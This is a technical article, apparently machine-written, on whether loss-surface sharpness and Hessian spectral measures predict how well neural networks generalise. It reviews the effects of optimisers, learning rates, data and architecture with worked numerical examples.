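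In these comparisons, however, sharpness measures mostly did little or no better than simple rules of thumb. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, the rule that smaller batches give a smaller generalisation gap ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, against 79% for the best sharpness measure. For learning rate and weight decay, the rule of thumb and the measure were within two percentage points of each other. Sharpness had its clearest advantage for the choice of optimiser, where it ordered 65% of pairs correctly and the rule of thumb 47%. However, results for the Hessian itself are least consistent when the optimiser varies.

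## Why does the link weaken when the optimiser or the training schedule changes?

The link weakens because the optimiser and its learning rate (the size of its steps) largely determine how sharp a minimum training can reach, so sharpness reflects these settings as well as any property of the minimum that affects performance on new data. Sharpness and test error correlate when a change in settings lowers both, but the correlation disappears or reverses when the change lowers only one or moves them in opposite directions.

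### The learning rate limits the top eigenvalue

Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the gradient from the weights. Along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. With λ = 210, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. The distance grows whenever λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 here.

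Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training pushes the top Hessian eigenvalue up to the stability boundary of 2/η, where η is the step size. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. With η = 0.01, the top eigenvalue rose to 200 and then stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Convolutional networks and a small transformer behaved the same way.

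The step size can have a very large effect on sharpness. In a VGG classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the top Hessian eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,228. The same network trains successfully with η = 0.16, where the stability limit on that eigenvalue, 2/η, is 12.5.

Changing the learning rate during training changes the limit on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, and the top eigenvalue immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit. Many training schedules end with such cuts, including the one Xie and colleagues used. The final sharpness therefore depends partly on when the cuts come and how long training continues after them.

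Momentum also changes the limit on the top eigenvalue. With a step size of η = 0.01 and the common momentum value of 0.9, the limit is 380 for standard momentum and 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. When an optimiser uses small random batches, the top eigenvalue doesn't settle at a predictable value, but larger steps and smaller batches still lower it.

### Adam limits a different curvature

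Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian after the same division. If the Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1, one for each of two weights, and Adam divides their steps by 10 and 0.1, both preconditioned eigenvalues are 10. The preconditioned spectrum is then flat even though the raw eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100.

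Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, showed that full-batch Adam holds the top preconditioned eigenvalue near 38/η at its usual momentum setting, which is 380,000 for η = 0.0001. The raw top eigenvalue kept rising. When they ran Adam with fixed divisors, the raw eigenvalue mostly stopped rising as well, so the difference comes from the way Adam updates its divisors during training:

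1. The preconditioned eigenvalue crosses the limit, and the weights start to oscillate along a steep direction.
2. The oscillation produces large gradients.
3. The large gradients increase the divisors, which brings the preconditioned eigenvalue back below the limit.
4. The oscillation stops, and the weights continue into a region with higher raw curvature.

At larger learning rates, the weights sometimes moved to a flatter region instead. This may be why Adam ended at sharper minima when its learning rate was small. When Adam trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 to a fixed training loss, larger learning rates gave flatter minima and better test performance, so sharpness still predicted test performance among these runs.

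The ranking of optimisers by sharpness was not fixed. Momentum with a small learning rate reached sharper minima than Adam with a large one. But when the two took the same number of steps to reach the target loss, Adam's minimum was sharper, often by a wide margin.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, they trained transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay term. The top preconditioned eigenvalue fell as the learning rate rose at the start of training, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate fell at the end. Weight decay lowers the limit slightly, from 38,000 to about 37,998 for η = 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1.

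SGD and Adam constrain the top Hessian eigenvalue differently, so its raw value isn't directly comparable between them. Gradient descent limits it directly, while Adam limits it only after dividing by a factor that differs between weights and changes throughout training.

### Lower top eigenvalues without better accuracy

If the learning rate controls sharpness, researchers can vary it and check whether test accuracy changes with sharpness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) did this in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, using a VGG-11 classifier without batch normalisation. They trained it on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy, with batches of 100 or 5,000 images, and averaged the results over several random seeds. They tested dropout on a small fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST.

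| Change | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Larger SAM radius, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, large batches | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Dropout up to 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
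| Much higher dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added | Changes little | Rises at high learning rates, falls at low ones |

The first seven changes all lower the top eigenvalue, but only three of them improve accuracy. With small batches, the results fit the idea that flatter minima do better on new data. With large batches, the top eigenvalue still follows 2/η, but raising the learning rate η beyond some point no longer improves accuracy. Some small-batch networks were also much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar top eigenvalues.

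The third row affects the batch-size link, which is otherwise the most dependable one. A network trained with batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.005 had about the same accuracy as one trained with batches of 500 and a rate of 0.025, but it was sharper because its learning rate was smaller. In Balsubramani's Wide-ResNets, a 64-fold larger batch went with both a sharper minimum and a larger gap, but the learning rate was only eight times higher. The result of a batch-size comparison therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the learning rate.

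Kaur and colleagues also found that lower sharpness still went with better accuracy in VGG-11 with batch normalisation, where higher learning rates and SAM improved accuracy with large batches. They tested only the top eigenvalue, estimated on part of the training data, and they note that their findings may not hold for the trace. Their results show that a smaller top eigenvalue doesn't always mean better accuracy, though it can in particular settings.

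### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether a better measure of sharpness would restore the link. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. With a radius of 0.002, each weight can change by up to 0.2%. If a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, the product uv changes by at most about 0.4%, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Rescaling the weights this way therefore doesn't change the measure. In some tests they also divided the network's outputs by their standard deviation, so that larger outputs alone would not make a network look flatter.

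They measured the worst rise in loss within that radius for three large groups of models:

- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** The 56 models differed in data augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalised outputs, sharpness separated the models trained with dropout or a similar technique from the others, but it did not separate good models from bad ones. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest test error.
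- **CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.** CLIP is an image model that had already trained on a much larger collection. Sharpness did not identify the best of the 72 models on ordinary ImageNet test images. On three altered versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches, the flatter models did consistently worse.
- **BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI.** This task asks whether one sentence follows from another. The 50 models differed only in their random seed and did about equally well on MNLI, but on one harder test their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

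The learning rate may explain the CLIP result. A high learning rate gives a flatter minimum, but it also moves the model further from what it learned on the larger collection, and that earlier training had made it robust to unusual images. For image classifiers trained from scratch, a high learning rate often helps. Whether flatter minima go with lower or higher test error may therefore depend on whether a high learning rate helps or hurts in that setting.

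Some of these large models had not fully fitted their training data, so the gradient may have influenced the measured sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the SAM radius and two kinds of data augmentation. They kept only the models with at most 1% training error.

The ResNets' correlation held only among networks trained with the same augmentation. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even when augmentation was the same. Without normalised outputs, their correlation coefficient was −0.68, and some models whose sharpness differed tenfold had the same test error. Other definitions of sharpness and other radii gave similar results.

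Sharpness tracked the learning rate more consistently than it tracked test error. In both architectures, networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter, most clearly among networks trained with the same augmentation. Since batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect training noise, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that studies varying these settings mostly measure one underlying trend.

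Their experiments with diagonal linear networks suggest that no single definition of sharpness will work everywhere. The task was to recover a list of 200 numbers, 90% of them zero. With a suitable rescaling, half the trace of the Hessian equals the sum of the absolute values of the network's estimates. That sum predicts test loss well when most of the true numbers are zero, and its rank correlation with test loss was about 0.8. The top eigenvalue depends only on the largest estimate, which would predict test loss better if the true numbers were all of similar size.

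### Confident predictions shrink the Hessian

Training time also changes sharpness, mainly through the cross-entropy loss. A classifier turns its outputs into a probability p for each class, and the loss on an example is −ln p for the correct class. The total curvature of this loss with respect to the outputs is 1 − Σp², summed over the classes. For ten classes, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the wrong ones, the curvature varies with the probability of the correct class as follows.

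| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.189 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.0199 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

Both columns fall about a hundredfold as the classifier becomes more confident, although its answer is correct in every row. Balsubramani showed that for any correctly classified example with loss ℓ, the curvature lies between ℓ − ℓ²/2 and 2ℓ.

The Hessian with respect to the weights contains the loss's curvature in the outputs, multiplied by the first derivatives of the outputs. It therefore shrinks as that curvature shrinks, unless those derivatives grow fast enough to compensate. In the 2021 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the top eigenvalue typically dropped at the end of training with cross-entropy, but not with squared-error loss, whose curvature in the outputs is constant.

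A long training run can flatten the loss surface around a network's weights without improving its accuracy. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, trained a small vision transformer with AdamW on images from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and tested it on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 100 and 450 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the Hessian eigenvalues shrank towards zero, while training and test accuracy hardly changed.

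Gabdullin also used the top eigenvalue to choose between epochs. In a ResNet-20, the top eigenvalue was smallest at epoch 1,000, where test accuracy was 55.4%. Selecting by the ratio between the most negative and the largest eigenvalue gave epoch 300, with 56.9%. For the transformer, selecting by the top eigenvalue gave 56.4% and selecting by the ratio gave 56.8%. These differences are too small to show that the ratio is a better guide, but the results show that the top eigenvalue can keep falling long after accuracy has stopped improving.

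### SGD, Adam and Lion compared

Confidence also explains much of a reversal that Balsubramani reported in October 2026. He trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 with momentum SGD, Adam and Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient.

| | Momentum SGD and Adam | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 9 to 103 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Training loss | about 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.000006 to 0.00035 |
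| Gap | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.52 to 0.58 |

The networks trained with Lion were the flattest and had the largest gap. Across the three optimisers, the top eigenvalue, the trace and a third measure based on the product of the largest eigenvalues all correlated with the gap in the opposite direction to that predicted by the flat-minima hypothesis. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and when Lion was excluded, eight of the nine correlations had the expected direction.

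The training losses are so small that the gap between test and training loss almost equals the test loss. Lion's test loss was therefore much higher than Adam's, but its test error was no higher, probably because the networks trained with Lion were more confident when they were wrong, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. That confidence would also make the training loss very flat. When test error replaced the gap, eight of the nine correlations had the expected direction even with Lion included, though again none was significant.

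A separate experiment on ResNet-20 showed a similar conflict. After 50 epochs, networks trained with plain SGD had top eigenvalues of 960 to 1,097, compared with 158 to 202 with momentum. Plain SGD had the smallest generalisation gap but the highest test error, 11.5% compared with about 9.1%. Its greater sharpness was therefore consistent with its higher test error but not with its smaller gap.

The third measure also depends on how the weights are scaled. When Balsubramani rescaled the weights of one trained Wide-ResNet without changing its function, the measure changed by up to 99 on a logarithmic scale. Its whole range across 12 networks trained with different optimisers was 241. Some differences between optimisers may therefore be no larger than the change from rescaling one network.

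Function-space curvature, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs averaged over the inputs, avoids this problem because it depends only on what the network computes. Balsubramani measured it in ResNet-20s trained for 50 epochs with plain SGD and two forms of momentum. With batches of 32, its top eigenvalue correlated at 0.60 with the gap. With batches of 8,192, the correlations for three versions of the measure were between −0.60 and −0.76. The large-batch networks were still far from fitting their training data, with losses of 0.62 to 1.28.

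Measuring curvature in function space removed the dependence on coordinates but did not make the sign of its correlation with the generalisation gap reliable. This curvature closely followed the training loss at both batch sizes, and the training loss correlated with the gap at 0.44 for small batches and −0.55 for large ones. Lion's solutions were the flattest by this measure, with a trace about a hundred times smaller than momentum SGD's.

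### Ranking optimisers by spectral slope

The spectral slope avoids part of this trouble, because it stays the same if longer training shrinks all the eigenvalues evenly.

The learning rate could still affect the slope. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the next few eigenvalues after the largest also rise to about 2/η and level off there. Suppose a tenfold lower learning rate let the ten largest eigenvalues grow tenfold and left the others unchanged. The slope is the average of ln(λ_i/λ_K), so it would rise by 10 × ln 10 / K. At K = 1,000 the rise is 0.02, less than the standard error of Xie and colleagues' LeNet slopes. At K = 50 it is 0.46, more than the range of their ResNet-18 slopes across eleven optimisers.

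Some of those differences could therefore come from the adaptive methods' untuned learning rates, although the 2/η limit is not exact for the small batches that Xie and colleagues used.

For Adam-like optimisers, the raw slope also leaves out the divisors. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 100 and 1, the raw spectrum is steep and the preconditioned one is flat. Adam can keep training where the raw curvature is high, which may be why LeNets trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam-like optimisers had steeper spectra than those trained with SGD-like ones. This explanation does not involve test performance, so the difference is weak evidence that the slope predicts it.

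A theoretical result suggests that the measure should include the learning rate. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) treat training at the edge of stability as motion within a bounded set of weights that never settles at one point. They prove an upper bound on the largest generalisation gap within that set, which depends on the full Hessian spectrum. For gradient descent, each eigenvalue enters through ln|1 − ηλ|, which is positive when steps push nearby weights apart in that direction and negative when they bring them together. An eigenvalue of 150 gives −0.69 at η = 0.01 and +0.69 at η = 0.02. Two networks with identical spectra, and so identical slopes, can therefore have different bounds if their learning rates differ. However, a bound on the gap does not necessarily rank networks correctly.

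To rank optimisers fairly by slope, a study would need to train each one at several learning rates and compare networks with similar training losses. For adaptive methods, it would also need to measure the slope of the preconditioned spectrum. The slope would then have to predict test error better than the learning rate and the choice of optimiser, which are known before training starts.

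## How do the data and the architecture change the link?

The data and the architecture largely determine how sharp a network must be to fit its training examples. Changing either in a way that makes the fit sharper can improve test performance, worsen it or leave it unchanged, so sharpness values cannot be compared on a common scale across different data or architectures.

### Class proportions

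Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the Hessian's eigenvalues for linear networks trained as classifiers with squared-error loss. The target for each example is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a network with L layers fits its training data perfectly, the top eigenvalue is

λ_1 = L × α^(1 − 1/L)

where α is the share of training examples in the largest class. The formula assumes balanced layers, which stretch their inputs by matching amounts. It also assumes whitened inputs, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and all vary equally.

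With four layers and ten equal classes, α is 0.1 and the top eigenvalue is 0.71. If one class makes up half the examples, the top eigenvalue is 2.38, more than three times as large.

Singh and colleagues also give formulas for the other eigenvalues, so we can see how class proportions affect the whole spectrum. The table shows the results for a two-layer network with ten input features and two classes.

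| | Classes split 50/50 | Classes split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Trace | 17.0 | 15.2 |
| Slope over all 20 non-zero eigenvalues | 0.14 | 0.70 |

The uneven classes make the minimum sharper when measured by the top eigenvalue but flatter when measured by the trace. The slope formula gives a value five times as large, although neither spectrum follows a power law. None of these measurements uses test data. Singh and colleagues argue that uneven datasets are, if anything, easier to learn, since a dataset with only one class is trivial.

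The formula was tested on 5,000 images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the share of one class varied. With whitened images, the top eigenvalue rose with the largest class's share, even when the starting weights were ordinary and unbalanced. In tanh networks, the values differed somewhat from the formula but followed the same trend. With the original images, sharpness had no consistent relation to the class share, so class counts can't be used to predict the sharpness of an ordinary image classifier.

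### Training-set size and depth

The formula does not contain the number of training examples, and Singh and colleagues conclude that sharpness doesn't depend on that number. Cohen and colleagues, however, had found in 2021 that sharpness grows with the size of the training set.

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, explain the growth with a quantity they call dataset difficulty:

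Q = Σ (d_i/σ_i)²

Here σ_i is the strength of the i-th main direction of variation in the inputs, and d_i is the part of the labels that lies along it. Fitting labels that depend on directions with small σ_i requires large weights, which make Q large. For a linear network with L layers and N training examples, the predicted sharpness is (σ_1²/N) × Q^(1 − 1/L).

For cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, increasing the number of images from 100 to 1,000 raised Q from 0.22 to 44 and the predicted sharpness of a two-layer network from 365 to 5,243. The prediction comes from a network with one unit per layer, but it also works for wider ones. Over 50 random subsets of the data, the prediction correlated at 0.99 with the measured top eigenvalue in a five-layer linear network and at 0.81 in a four-layer tanh network.

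The two results are compatible. Whitening makes every σ_i² equal to N, so with labels of 1 and −1, Q is 1 and the predicted sharpness is 1 for any N. On this account, dataset size affects sharpness for real images because they vary much more in some directions than in others.

The effect of depth also depends on the data. Going from two layers to five lowers the predicted sharpness from 365 to 231 with 100 images, but raises it from 5,243 to 16,391 with 1,000 images. Other parts of the architecture can change sharpness without changing what the network computes. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the top eigenvalue of the flattest solution is proportional to H^(2/L − 1), where L is the number of layers and H is the number of parallel chains of layers whose outputs add up. With four layers, going from one chain to four halves this eigenvalue.

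Yoo and colleagues used a learning rate η so small that the 2/η limit on the top eigenvalue had no effect. At an ordinary learning rate, training on either of two datasets could raise the top eigenvalue to that limit, and the difference in top eigenvalue between the datasets would disappear.

### More data, smaller minima

If extra data makes minima sharper and also improves test performance, the flat-minima hypothesis ranks such networks in the wrong order. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested this using the volume of a minimum, which is the size of the region around the trained weights where the training loss stays below 0.1. They moved the weights in 500 random directions until the loss crossed that threshold, then calculated the volume from the distances.

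In one comparison, networks were trained on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST images, and the volume of each network's minimum was measured on the same 60 images. All the networks fitted those 60 images. The network trained only on them had by far the largest volume and the lowest test accuracy, so on the same loss surface the smaller minima generalized better.

They also measured each network on its own training set. The largest distance fell as a power of the number of training images.

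| Network and data | Test accuracy, all the data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Fall in distance for ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.7% | 67.5% | 34% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.1% | 70.5% | 18% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 19.7% | 54% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 23.0% | 42% |

The distances shrink more slowly in the convolutional networks, which also do better on test data. But the percentages depend on the loss threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the fully connected MNIST network's percentage is 46%.

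When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the batch size or used SAM, a larger volume went with better test accuracy, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. The sign of the correlation therefore depended on whether the networks differed in training method or data. Adding wrongly labelled images also shrank the volume, but it lowered test accuracy. A small volume can thus result from adding either good or bad data.

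The pattern was weaker outside image classification. On a spiral-shaped toy dataset and on arithmetic modulo 97, the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. In the arithmetic task, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 500 steadily shrank the volume and greatly raised test accuracy, while the training loss barely changed.

Xie and colleagues' LeNets fit the image results, since their slope rose with the size of the training set from 1,000 images onwards.

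### Uneven noise in the labels

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear network with several outputs, trained on noisy labels y = Vx + ε, where V is the matrix to learn and the noise ε can be stronger in some outputs than in others. Infinitely many weight settings compute Vx exactly, and their Hessian traces range from a fixed minimum to infinity.

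Earlier work showed that SGD with a small learning rate η approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. At a minimum, the batch gradients come only from the label noise. This extra term determines which minimum SGD prefers:

1. The trace adds up how sensitive each output is to the weights (the squared length of its gradient) and counts all outputs equally.
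2. The extra term adds up the same sensitivities but multiplies each by the variance of that output's noise.
3. If the noise is equally strong in every output, the two sums are proportional, and SGD prefers the flattest minimum.
4. If one output is much noisier, SGD reduces that output's sensitivity and lets the others grow, which increases the trace.

For a network with three layers, two inputs and two outputs, with V the identity matrix, their formula gives a trace of 12 when both outputs are equally noisy. The trace is 32 when the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the other, and 258 when the ratio is 100. The flattest minimum has a trace of 12 in all three cases. The network computes the same function each time, so its error against noise-free labels stays the same while the trace rises more than twentyfold.

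The theorem fixes every eigenvalue as well as the trace, so the data determine the spectral slope in this model too. The paper's list of contributions describes sharpness as inversely proportional to the noise imbalance, but in its theorem and experiments sharpness increases with the imbalance.

Xu and colleagues found the same trend in small ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer. Sharpness levelled off when the noise was very uneven, which they attributed to slow convergence. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the rise in sharpness, as the theory predicts, because full-batch training has no gradient noise at a minimum. The theory covers only small learning rates and doesn't explain the edge of stability. Xu and colleagues also note that a very large learning rate might suppress the effect.

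They suggest that label noise may be uneven in language models, because words like "the" are easy to predict and nouns are hard. Class imbalance may also make it uneven.

### Equally flat networks, opposite test results

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest minima always do well on test data. Their inputs are lists of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Whether the flattest minima did well depended on small changes to the network.

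| Version of the network | All flattest minima do well on test data | SAM does well on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that each hidden unit adds to its weighted input. Layer normalisation rescales the hidden values separately for each example. The positive results in the middle column are theorems that assume enough suitable training data.

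In the network with a bias, suppose exactly one hidden unit is active on a training example, with value h and output weight a, so the network's output is ah. The squared length of the output's gradient is then h² + 31a², where 31 is the squared length of the input plus 1 for the bias. A correct output requires |ah| = 1, so this sum is at least 2√31, or 11.1. The trace is twice the average of this sum over the training examples, so it is at least 22.3. Wen and colleagues showed that the bound also holds when several units are active.

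Two very different networks reach the bound, both with h ≈ 2.36 and output weights of ±1/h:

- **A network that memorises.** It has 100 hidden units, one for each training example x_i, and each computes h(x_i·x − 29) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The product x_i·x is 30 for the example itself and at most 28 for any other input, so each unit is active on one input only. The network answers 0 to every input it has not seen.
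- **A network that solves the task.** It has four hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers. The unit for signs s_1 and s_2 computes h(s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 − 1) if that is positive, and its output weight is s_1s_2/h. The network answers every possible input correctly.

Both networks have the smallest trace possible for a network that fits the training data, but one fails on every new input and the other on none.

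The two networks also have different spectra. In the memorising network, no two examples share a unit, so the Hessian has 100 equal eigenvalues of 0.22 and the slope is exactly zero. In the four-unit network, which solves the task, about 25 examples share each unit and their gradients reinforce one another. This gives four eigenvalues of about 3.2, while the other 96 average about 0.1. The network that solves the task is therefore 14 times sharper by the top eigenvalue and has the steeper spectrum. Selecting for a smaller slope would favour the memorising network unless a test of the power-law fit excluded it first.

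SAM with a batch size of one gave the network with a bias a much lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay did, but much worse test accuracy. Without a bias, SAM reached perfect test accuracy. In that network, a unit that is active on an input x is never active on −x, so it cannot single out one input. With layer normalisation, flat memorising networks exist too, but SAM found networks that were almost always right, so something other than the low trace must have led it to them.

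The memorising construction works whenever a plane can separate each training example from the others. This is always possible when the points lie on a sphere, as the inputs in the example above do. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved that a two-layer network can fit any labels on such points while the Hessian's top eigenvalue is only slightly above 1 when there are many examples.

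They also trained identical networks at the same learning rate, 0.4, on two datasets with 50 input features and noisy labels. When the inputs were points on a sphere, the squared error against the noise-free labels was 1.02, about equal to the noise variance of 1, so the network had memorised the noise. When they were points on 20 straight lines, the error was 0.07. The 2/η limit on the top eigenvalue was 5 in both cases, but the network performed well on test data only when the inputs lay on lines. Real images seem to fall between these two cases. With MNIST images as inputs, networks resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps, whereas with random Gaussian inputs they fitted the noise quickly.

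### Comparisons across datasets and architectures

Sharpness comparisons are most meaningful between networks with the same architecture and the same training set, including its size, class proportions and label noise. Among image classifiers trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data, the sharper network is likely to do better on test data. Wrong labels also make minima sharper, so sharpness does not reliably indicate which network will do better when the datasets differ in quality. When architectures differ, even adding or removing a bias term can determine whether the flattest minima generalize well.

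Using the spectral slope solves only part of this problem. The slope stays the same when all eigenvalues are multiplied by the same number, but class proportions, label noise and the way examples share hidden units also change the ratios between eigenvalues.

The number of classes also affects which part of the spectrum the fit covers. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the class structure that Papyan found would take up about 10,000 eigenvalues, so a fit to the top 1,000 would cover only that structure. For CIFAR-10, the same fit would cover mostly the main bulk.

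A study that covers several datasets or architectures should compute the rank correlation separately for each combination and report how often the correlation has the predicted sign.

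## Do measures of the spectrum's shape predict better than measures of its size?

Dinh and colleagues object to sharpness because rescaling a network's weights can change it without changing the network's function. In a ReLU network, whole layers can be rescaled this way. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by c and dividing those of the next by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling changes the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so several researchers have turned to measures of the spectrum's shape.

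### Rescaling two weights

We can add a ReLU between the weights of the earlier two-weight network, which has loss ½(uv − 1)². At a minimum where both weights are positive, the Hessian has diagonal entries v² and u² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are u² + v² and 0. The table shows what changes when the weights go from u = v = 1 to u = c and v = 1/c.

| c | Curvature in u | Curvature in v | Top eigenvalue and trace | Top eigenvalue after adaptive rescaling |
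|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 | 2 |

The last column uses adaptive sharpness, a measure Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021 that lets each weight move in proportion to its size. Near a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the matching weight, which here gives a 2×2 matrix of 1s for every c.

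Adaptive sharpness still measures size, because doubling the loss doubles it. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it correlated well with generalisation when Kwon and colleagues introduced it, but found less favourable results in their own tests.

### What rescaling does to the slope

Multiplying a layer's weights by c divides that layer's Hessian by c². All the layer's eigenvalues change by the same factor, so the slope of its spectrum stays the same, just as it does when the whole loss is multiplied by a constant. The slope of the whole Hessian's spectrum can change, because rescaling one layer changes its eigenvalues relative to those of the other layers.

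Suppose two layers, A and B, each have eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, and the Hessian entries linking the layers are zero. We then double the weights of layer A and halve those of layer B.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of layer A | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Eigenvalues of layer B | 4, 2, 1 | 16, 8, 4 |
| Slope of each layer (K = 3) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Slope of the whole Hessian (K = 6) | 0.69 | 2.08 |

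The network computes the same function, but its overall slope has tripled. The effect would be smaller if every layer followed a power law with the same slope s over a long range. The number of eigenvalues above a value λ would then be proportional to λ^(−1/s) in each layer and in their sum, so the whole Hessian would keep the slope s. Calvo's curvature slopes for single layers ranged from about 1.6 to 3.9, which makes a common slope unlikely. If the slopes differ, then for a large enough c the K largest eigenvalues all come from one layer, and the overall slope becomes that layer's slope.

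Xie and colleagues measured the slope of the whole Hessian's spectrum, so Dinh and colleagues' objection applies to their measure too. The objection may matter little for their networks, because they trained them with weight decay. Weight decay penalises u² + v², which is 2 at c = 1 and about 100 at c = 10, so it pushes training away from weights of very unequal size.

### Rényi sharpness

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, measure how unevenly the curvature of one layer is spread over its directions. They divide each eigenvalue of the layer's Hessian by the trace to get shares p_i that add up to 1, and compute the Rényi entropy of order α:

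H_α = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ p_i^α

Rényi sharpness is −H_α. It equals 0 if one direction has all the curvature and −ln n if all n directions share it equally. At order 2, it is minus the logarithm of the participation ratio. For the bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the order-2 sharpness is ln 0.82, or −0.20. A bowl with eigenvalues 6 and 6 gets −0.69, so it counts as flatter. Orders below 1 give more weight to the small eigenvalues, and orders above 1 give more weight to the large ones.

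Rescaling a whole layer, as Dinh and colleagues described, leaves the shares unchanged, so it doesn't affect Rényi sharpness. But in a ReLU network, rescaling a single hidden unit can change Rényi sharpness without changing the function. This rescaling multiplies the unit's incoming weights by c and divides its outgoing weight by c. For example, if two hidden units are never active on the same example and their outgoing weights each have curvature 1, rescaling one unit with c = 3 changes the eigenvalues of the outgoing layer from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1. Rényi sharpness of order 2 rises from −0.69 to −0.20, and the layer's slope rises from 0 to 1.10, but adaptive sharpness doesn't change.

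Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is invariant only to scaling. *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry* also distinguishes measures that are invariant to rescaling from those that are invariant to any reparameterisation, and proposes one of the second kind.

### The bounds behind Rényi sharpness

Zhang and colleagues also prove two upper bounds on the loss on new data. The shorter proof goes as follows:

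1. Consider the ellipsoid of weights around the minimum in which the loss rises by at most a fixed amount. A standard theorem bounds the loss on new data by a term that grows as this ellipsoid shrinks.
2. The ellipsoid's volume depends on the curvature only through ln det H, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues.
3. This sum equals n ln Tr(H) + Σ ln p_i, where n is the number of weights in the layer.
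4. The second term, Σ ln p_i, is never larger than −H_α, so −H_α can replace it in the bound.
5. Rescaling can give the trace any value, so they treat n ln Tr(H) as a constant.

The last step discards most of the bound. In a layer with 10,000 weights, H_α lies between 0 and 9.2, while a 1% change in the trace changes n ln Tr(H) by about 100.

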